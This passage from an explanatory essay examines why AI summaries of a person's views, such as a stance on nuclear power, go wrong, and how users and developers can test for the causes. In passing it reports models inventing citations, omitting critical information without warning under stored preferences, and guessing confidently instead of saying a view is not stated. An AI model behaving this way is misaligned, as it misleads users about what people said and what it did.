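u + 2(1 − u) ≤ 1.29, which gives u ≥ 0.71

Gemini Flash gave the same answer all four times in 71% of tasks. Its most common answer was right in 27.5% of all tasks. Even if all of those were unanimous tasks, its unanimous answers would have been right only 27.5 / 71 ≈ 39% of the time, so they were wrong at least 61% of the time.

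If a user repeats a request three times and gets "opposes nuclear power" each time, this shows that the model tends to produce that answer about them, but it is very little evidence that their posts support it.

This is partly because chatbots vary their answers less than their uncertainty would justify. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) had GPT-4o answer opinion polls as people of a given age, sex, race, education, income and party. They ran 100 combinations of person and question 50 times each, and in 57% of the combinations, all 50 answers were identical. When they told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 attempts.

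Training models to follow instructions seems to make this worse. In all three model families that Jang and colleagues compared, the instruction-trained version matched the requested mix less closely than the version without that training. If the same thing happens in summaries, a model may write "opposes" every time, rather than seven times in ten, when the evidence supports a 70% chance that the user is opposed.

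Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks on questions with one right answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Agreement and correctness were correlated in every test the paper ran, but only loosely.

Letting the model reason first doesn't remove the problem. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with and without step-by-step reasoning on five sets of maths, science and general knowledge questions. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when the model reasoned first. The models were also wrong less often with reasoning, but the errors that remained were harder to notice by asking again.

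Asking another company's model is better than asking the same model again, though perhaps by less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often give the same wrong answer, and that this overlap is greater among more accurate models.

### Finding the right position and then rejecting it

If the model's answers are too similar, one fix is to ask for different ones. Zhao and colleagues had the models propose four different comments at once and give each a probability, then took the most probable comment.

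The user's actual position now appeared among Gemini Flash's four proposals in 73.2% of tasks, more than twice as often as before. But Gemini Flash ranked it first in only 34.8% of those tasks, compared with the 25% expected from picking one of the four at random. Its overall accuracy was therefore 0.732 × 0.348 ≈ 25.5%, slightly lower than when it gave only one answer. Gemini Pro and Qwen3-8B had the same difficulty.

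This is a bit surprising, because Jang and colleagues found that asking for probabilities works well for groups. When GPT-4o directly estimated how Americans would answer a poll question, its error was less than half as large as when it played one invented respondent after another. So a model can estimate fairly well how opinion divides on nuclear power and still be poor at guessing one person's view. Even a cautious summary, such as "probably opposed", may describe people like the user more accurately than it describes the user.

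Training on real comments didn't help either. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to produce users' comments, followed by their positions. The model got better at predicting the wording of comments by users it hadn't trained on, but its accuracy on positions was 19.5%, compared with 27.8% before this training under matching settings. Some of the drop came from answers that chose "other" or stopped before naming a position. Even so, a model can evidently learn to write more like users without getting better at predicting what they think.

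### Weighing the model's preference against the user's comments

The remedy that Zhao and colleagues propose calculates two scores for every position on the list and adds them together.

The first score, *B*, is the model's own preference. For each position *j*, *B* is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that position, given the discussion and the user's history. These logarithms are negative, and a value closer to zero means the position is more likely.

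The second score, *S*, comes from up to eight of the user's old comments, chosen for their similarity to the new discussion. The model reads each comment separately and judges how likely its author is to take each position, which gives the probabilities pᵢ(j) for comment *i*. It also judges how likely it is that the comment says nothing about the question. One minus that probability is the comment's relevance, wᵢ. S is then an average in which relevant comments count for more:

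S(j) = Σᵢ wᵢ log pᵢ(j) / Σᵢ wᵢ

The last step combines the scores and turns them into probabilities:

P(j) = e^(aB(j) + bS(j)) / Σₖ e^(aB(k) + bS(k))

The weights *a* and *b* determine how much each score counts. The researchers fitted them on tasks where they knew the user's actual position, and left the model unchanged.

The table shows an example with an invented user and a question with two positions. The model's preference is "against", but the user's comments suggest "for".

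| | Against nuclear power | For nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| B (model's preference) | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| S (user's comments) | −1.25 | −0.35 |
| B + S | −1.75 | −1.85 |
| Probability with a = 1, b = 1 | 52% | 48% |
| B + 2S | −3.0 | −2.2 |
| Probability with a = 1, b = 2 | 31% | 69% |

With equal weights, the model's preference narrowly outweighs the comments, and the prediction is "against". Doubling the weight on the comments changes the prediction to "for". The two positions tie at b = 1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11, because "against" leads by 1.0 on B and "for" leads by 0.9 on S.

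The method uses the same two weights for every user, although the right weighting depends on the person. A low *b* suits people who hold the views one would expect of them, but someone with an unexpected view, such as an environmentalist who supports nuclear power, needs a high *b*.

S alone also can't distinguish a well-documented view from a faint hint, a weakness that would matter more in a summary. Because S is an average, eight comments that clearly favour reactors count for no more than one. The weights are also rescaled, so only relative relevance affects S. If a user's only two comments have relevance 0.02 and 0.01, they get two thirds and one third of the weight, just as they would at 0.8 and 0.4.

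### How much the remedy gained

Qwen3-8B had a macro F1 of 19.27 out of 100 when positions were scored by the model's preference alone, and the combined method raised this to 21.83. Accuracy rose from 25.9% to 28.0%, or 17 more correct answers out of 781. The combined method got about nine more answers right than simply asking Qwen3-8B for a prediction.

Macro F1 is noisy here because it gives equal weight to every position taken in every discussion. The 781 tasks cover 497 such positions, so many positions depend on a single user.

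The researchers also tested whether the gain depended on using the user's own comments. They kept B and the weights the same but calculated S from another user's comments. Macro F1 fell to 19.93, not far above the 19.00 that the method scored without S. This is consistent with S capturing something specific to the user, but the drop may not be real, since its 95% interval runs from −0.17 to 3.90 points. The interval for the gain from adding S, 0.14 to 5.28, only just excludes zero, and neither result was significant after correcting for two comparisons.

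Choosing a user's comments by similarity to the new discussion worked about as well as using their most recent comments, which gave a macro F1 of 22.30.

Other studies have also found that personal data can add little. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), models predicting a person's answers scored 0.748 for individual accuracy when they had rich data about that person and 0.746 when they had only demographic data. Random answers scored 0.629. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) had models predict personality questionnaires from a person's writing, and the predictions were often close to what the models would predict for people in general. A low average error can hide this, since a guess near the average is fairly close for most people.

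Models do much better when people have answered many direct questions. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) cites a study by Park and colleagues in which models working from two-hour interviews and surveys matched people's answers to a large American social survey 72.8% of the time. When the same people answered again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only 79.5% of the time. This test and Stance-Bench are too different to compare their percentages directly, but an interviewer can ask about topics missing from a comment history, which covers only what the user happened to argue about.

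An earlier paper, *Predicting User Stances from Target-Agnostic Information using Large Language Models* (2024), reported more promising results from posts. Its models predicted users' stances from posts that never mention the topic in question. As the models received more of these posts, their predictions quickly became about as good as stance labels based on posts that do mention the topic. Results varied by topic, and Stance-Bench may be harder because the model must identify one of several specific positions in a particular argument.

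### When somebody else's message changes

What other people say to the user can also influence a predictor. *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) used 1,821 Reddit conversations about the DeepSeek, Claude and Llama families of AI models. The researchers hid one user's final message and had GPT-5.2 predict whether that user was positive, neutral or negative about the AI model under discussion.

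The prediction matched the stance that GPT-5.2 found in the full conversation 77.6% of the time. That is far above the 28% or so in Stance-Bench, and the tasks differ in ways that explain much of the gap. There were three options instead of six, and the user had usually already written about the same subject earlier in the conversation. (The comparison also checks one GPT-5.2 reading against another, so a mistake that appears in both counts as a success.)

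Another model then rewrote the last message from a different participant, leaving the user's own words unchanged, and GPT-5.2 predicted the user's stance again. The table shows the average change in predicted stance, with negative scored as −1, neutral as 0 and positive as +1. The nuclear energy column comes from a repeat of the experiment with 300 more conversations.

| Change to the other person's message | AI models | Nuclear energy |
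|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase with the same content | −0.007 | −0.003 |
| Clearer explanation of the user's concerns | +0.031 | +0.033 |
| New arguments in favour | +0.080 | +0.063 |
| A meme in favour | +0.088 | +0.054 |

The paper reports the effects of new arguments and memes on AI models as +44.8% and +49.3%. These percentages are relative to the average starting stance, which was only 0.179, so they don't mean that nearly half the users changed sides. On nuclear energy, the new arguments had the same net effect as moving 19 of the 300 users one step, for example from neutral to positive.

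Paraphrasing the message made almost no difference on average, which suggests that its content mattered more than its exact wording. The size of the effect also depended on the model. In the conversations about Claude, new arguments moved Claude Sonnet 4.6's predictions by 0.079 and Qwen3.5-Plus's by 0.302.

These shifts aren't necessarily errors. People sometimes change their minds when they hear a good argument, and Zhang and colleagues prompted the models to consider how arguments and tone might influence the user. They didn't check the shifts against real people, so they can't tell whether the predictions moved too much or too little.

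A summary of someone's stated views, though, should not shift because of a reply they received. If a product fetches a thread in which an opponent of nuclear power replies persuasively to a supporter, the supporter's own posts are unchanged. A model that estimates how the reply might have affected the supporter is answering a different question from the one the user asked.

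## How to find the cause of a wrong summary and check the next one

A bad search, a missed joke and a leading question can all produce the sentence "The user opposes nuclear power". A user can tell these causes apart by repeating the request with one thing changed, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did when they left out X's guidelines one at a time.

The author should first reread the posts. If they changed their mind and never posted about it, the summary may reflect the posts correctly. The author should also save the exact request and answer, since a second run may not reproduce the search or the mistake.

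### Changing one thing at a time

In the table, the author's posts support nuclear power and the summary says they oppose it.

| Test | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ask which posts the answer used, and open them | Clear statements of support are missing, or some posts are someone else's | Retrieval, or lost author names |
| Paste all the relevant posts into the request, with dates | The summary is now right | Retrieval, or posts damaged on the way to the model |
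| Remove the author's name, biography and party | The summary is now right | The model's expectations about that kind of person |
| Reword the request neutrally | The summary is now right | An assumption in the original request |
| Start a new conversation with memory off | The summary is now right | A stored note, or something earlier in the chat |
| Reverse the posts' stance, using plain statements | See below | The model's prior, or the wording of the posts |

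The quickest test is to ask the model for the posts, but a search log, if the product shows one, is more reliable than the model's reply. Joshi (2025) describes a similar problem with chatbot memory in *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*. When a user asked ChatGPT what it knew about their personal life, its answer didn't fully match the saved memories in the settings.

Opening the posts also shows who wrote them. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) put facts from ten conversations into one memory store and asked about speakers who shared a name with someone else. In 54.3% of cases, the text given to the model included a fact from another speaker's conversation. Filtering the facts by conversation partner reduced this to 30.1%. This set-up makes mix-ups likely, so a search restricted to one X username should do much better.

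If pasting the posts corrects the summary, the fault was probably in what reached the model. If the summary is still wrong, the fault is in how the model reads or rewords the posts, or in something else in its context. The author should include complaints and old posts too, because a flattering selection would make almost any summary come out right. If the test has to be run in a different chatbot, it helps to start by pasting only the posts that the original product fetched. If that doesn't reproduce the error, the two products differ in some other way and the comparison is weak.

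Later tests should use the same pasted posts, so that a new search can't change the evidence. A test that removes the user's name should also remove clues to it, such as "speaking as a Green councillor". If the summary then changes from "opposes" to "unclear", that suggests the model was using the biography to fill a gap in the posts.

Starting a new conversation removes earlier messages, but stored notes about the user can carry over. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), stored preferences made models leave out critical information. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite omitted a critical item in 16% of its answers with neutral memories and in 64% in one of the conditions with a stored preference. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the same comparison gave 4% and 14%. Most of the omissions came without warning to the reader. A stored preference for short answers could also make a model drop "if someone deals with the waste"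 from a summary.

For this test, the product must stop *reading* its notes, but switching memory off may only stop it from saving new ones. According to TechRadar's *I checked Gemini's new Memory summary*, turning off Gemini's memory stops it from learning more about the user through that feature but doesn't erase old conversations.

The author can test whether the posts affect the summary by writing two sets of plain statements, one for nuclear power and one against, and requesting a summary of each. Testing only the set against nuclear power is not enough, because the original wrong summary was already "opposes", and the model might produce that answer again regardless of the posts. If both summaries are "opposes", the model's prior or the operator's instructions are outweighing the posts. If each summary matches its set, the model can summarize plain statements correctly, and the trouble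 is probably irony, quotation, negation or vagueness in the original posts.

Sometimes a wrong summary has two causes, such as a vague post and a Green Party biography. If the error occurs only when both are present, removing either one fixes it. If each can cause the error by itself, the user has to remove both at once to see a change. Users can't remove the operator's hidden instructions, but they can send the same posts to the model outside the product. Only the operator can test those instructions line by line.

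Developers can test a diagnostic method by planting a fault and checking whether the method finds it. *MemDoctor* (2026), which traces errors in the memories of AI agents to the stage that caused them, includes a prompt that instructs a model to choose a plausible wrong answer and change every record that gives the right one. The same approach would work for summaries. For example, a developer could hide the post in which a user announces a change of mind, then check whether the tests identify retrieval as the cause.

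### Why one run is not enough

If a fault occurs in 20% of runs, the chance that five runs all miss it is

(1 − 0.2)⁵ ≈ 0.33

An author who changes the wording and then gets five good summaries may therefore not have fixed the fault. The table gives the same calculation for other rates and the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

| How often the fault occurs | Chance that five runs miss it | Runs needed |
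|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |

The more changes you test, the more likely it is that one will seem to fix the error by chance. Four of the tests (pasting the posts, removing the name, rewording, and starting again without memory) check whether the error disappears. If the error occurs in 20% of runs and none of the four changes affects it, all five runs of a given test will be free of the error about 33% of the time. The chance that this happens in at least one of the four tests is 1 − (1 − 0.33)⁴, or about 80%. With 14 runs per test, it falls to about 16%.

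The user should first run the unchanged request several times to see how often the summary is wrong. If it is wrong in eight of ten runs with the biography and one of ten without it, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If the biography had no effect, a difference at least that large in that direction would occur only about 0.3% of the time. A drop from eight to seven with neutral wording is too small to distinguish from chance.

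The formula assumes that the runs are independent, so each run needs its own conversation. In a single chat, the model can see its previous answer and may repeat it. Repeated runs only measure how often the product makes a claim, and the unanimous wrong answers in Stance-Bench showed that a model can consistently make a wrong one.

### Quotations, dates and links

When a summary cites a dated post and links to it, as in "supports new reactors (post of 3 March 2025)", readers can check the claim against the post. The date helps them notice when an old view is presented as current, though they can't tell from the date whether the author still holds that view.

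The software should attach the link, because a model asked for references may invent them. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten commercial models on academic references and found invented ones only when the prompt explicitly asked for citations. The 3,030 responses without such a request contained no formal references at all. Telling a model to stick to the sources doesn't solve the problem. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) cites earlier work in which invented references remained common despite such instructions. Invented links may well be less common when the model has the user's posts in its context.

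A genuine link can still point to too little text to check the summary. *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) notes that generated citations may omit information a reader needs to verify a claim, especially the subject of the sentence. For example, "It'll be a disaster" doesn't show that a user opposes a reactor if "it" means closing the reactor.

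The stored text may also be wrong. *REMORA* (2026) describes a voice assistant that cites its records of what the user said. As background noise increased, its transcription error rate nearly doubled, but missing words stayed below 0.27%. Almost all the errors were wrong words in fluent sentences, and the assistant then used those sentences as evidence for later answers. *REMORA* recommends keeping the full text beside the summary. This lets a reader check the summary against the transcript, but checking the transcript itself requires the recording. The problem only affects posts that have to be transcribed, such as videos and voice notes.

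Matching each quotation exactly to the text of a post is the strongest check on wording. It would have caught the invented quotations at Ars Technica, but it may also reject an accurate quotation because one text uses a curly apostrophe and the other a straight one.

But a quote can match a post exactly and still reverse the user's view. For example, "we should build more reactors" is part of "I don't think we should build more reactors". The program should print the whole post, and the post above it if it's a reply. Even an exact match with the whole post can mislead if the post is ironic, as in "Brilliant idea, closing our cleanest power station".

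Matching also doesn't check whether the model chose the right passages. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) answers questions about research papers with passages copied from them, so the wording matches the source, but a model still chooses the passages. The paper notes that checking is tedious and people often skip it. If nobody opens the links, they only make the summary look more trustworthy.

### Room for "not stated" and "inferred"

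If a form accepts only "supports" or "opposes", the model has to guess when the posts don't state a view. Adding "not stated" lets it avoid guessing, but it may still guess. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) mentions one possible reason, that training on human ratings can penalise "I don't know" and reward a confident answer.

Li and colleagues' stance-labelling test suggests how much a "neutral" option helps. Even the strongest models often misjudged when to use it, but they rarely reversed a stance.

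An easy test is to ask the model for the user's view on a topic they have never posted about. If the answer is anything other than "not stated", the model's other answers about the user's views may be wrong too.

A model may also answer "not stated" because the search missed the relevant posts. For example, it may have read ten posts that don't mention reactors, while the archive contains thirty by the same author that do. "Not stated in the ten posts I read" would be more accurate, and would prompt the author to check the retrieval step.

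A different problem is that readers can mistake the model's guess for something the user said. Listing the two separately deals with this. "Posts often about solar panels" goes in one list and "probably opposes nuclear power" in the other, where the user can see it and object. In MirageBench, models made few incorrect claims when they had to mark each one as stated or inferred.

This sorting is unreliable because the same model does it, and the MirageBench models applied very different standards to their own claims. A model that takes a sarcastic remark literally will also put "praises the closure" under things the user said. Requiring a quotation for every entry in that list would let a reader who recognises the sarcasm spot the error.

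### A check by a second system

A product can use another model to check whether the posts support each claim in the summary. MirageBench's judge nearly always agreed with a human checker on this question, but it compared each answer with only three short facts. Checking a summary against hundreds of posts, some of them ironic, would be harder.

Even a good checker raises many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose 5% of the claims in a product's summaries are wrong, and the checker flags 95% of the wrong claims and 5% of the right ones. In 10,000 claims, it flags 475 wrong ones and 475 right ones, so half of its warnings are mistaken. The checker is still useful if a person reviews the flagged claims, but deleting them automatically would remove as many right claims as wrong ones.

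Some checkers don't read the sources. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* trained a small classifier to spot invented references from their text alone. Given one invented and one real reference, it ranked the invented one as more suspicious about 83% of the time, even when the reference came from a model whose output it hadn't been trained on. It relied mainly on the number of authors, because invented references list fewer. A false sentence about someone's politics probably contains no such clue, so a checker needs to compare it with the person's posts.

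A second model that checks the summary against the same posts can't find the ones that retrieval missed. It should run its own search, preferably with different search terms. It may also misread the same joke as the first model, since models from different companies make many of the same errors.

### Whether the author is a reliable checker

The user knows what they meant by an ambiguous post, and no model or stranger can check that. But reading a wrong summary can change what people remember.

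Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno tested this in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, posted in September 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), they first had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarise two 25-second animated videos, five times per video. Both videos show a car hitting a pedestrian, and they differ mainly in whether the junction has a stop sign or a yield sign. All 20 summaries contained errors, and 19 left out the collision.

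For the memory test, participants watched one of the videos and returned 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary of it. Some read an accurate summary, and others read one the researchers had edited to name the wrong sign, so the experiment didn't test the models' own mistakes. Centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů* adds that participants read one sentence per page and had to answer from their memory of the video.

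The analysis included 328 people. Of those with the accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those with the misleading one. Guessing between the two options would give 50%, which is hard to distinguish from 44.8% if about half the participants were in each group.

The figures in TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge* don't establish its conclusion that more than half of the misled group had a false memory implanted. Some people had probably forgotten the sign, or never noticed it, and relied on the summary. The accurate summary would have helped such people too, so the 39-point gap combines the benefit of a correct summary with the harm of a wrong one.

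Knowing that an AI wrote the summary didn't protect readers much. TecnoAndroid reports 46.3% correct among misled readers who were told an AI wrote it and 43.4% among those told a person did, a difference that wasn't significant. People who distrusted AI did no better than people who trusted it. *First Impressions* (2026) found something similar with product reviews. Participants said they preferred other users' reviews, but AI summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them that way.

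None of this shows that a summary can make people forget their own opinions. The participants saw an unimportant road sign once, in a short cartoon, and had to rely on memory. Someone who has argued for nuclear power for years will almost certainly notice "opposes nuclear power" in a summary, and can look up their posts to check.

An author may not remember the details of an old opinion, such as whether a post from 2019 included a condition about waste, or which year they changed their mind. They would probably notice if a summary reversed their opinion but miss it if the summary dropped a condition, though Sim, Eiger and Kohno didn't test either case.

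People can also lose track of which ideas are theirs. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), participants came up with ideas and developed them, with or without AI. They later identified the source of an idea correctly 92.4% of the time when they had used no AI, but 37.7% of the time when the AI had supplied the idea and they had developed it alone. In the second case, they apparently often took credit for the AI's idea. Scott Shambaugh recognised that the quotations in Ars Technica weren't his, but he had only just written the post. An author may accept a plausible sentence as their own if it is attributed to something they wrote six years ago.

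An easy precaution is for the user to write down their position, with its conditions, before opening the summary, and then compare the summary with that note and the posts. It also helps if someone else reads the posts before seeing the summary and asks the user only about the ones they can't interpret.
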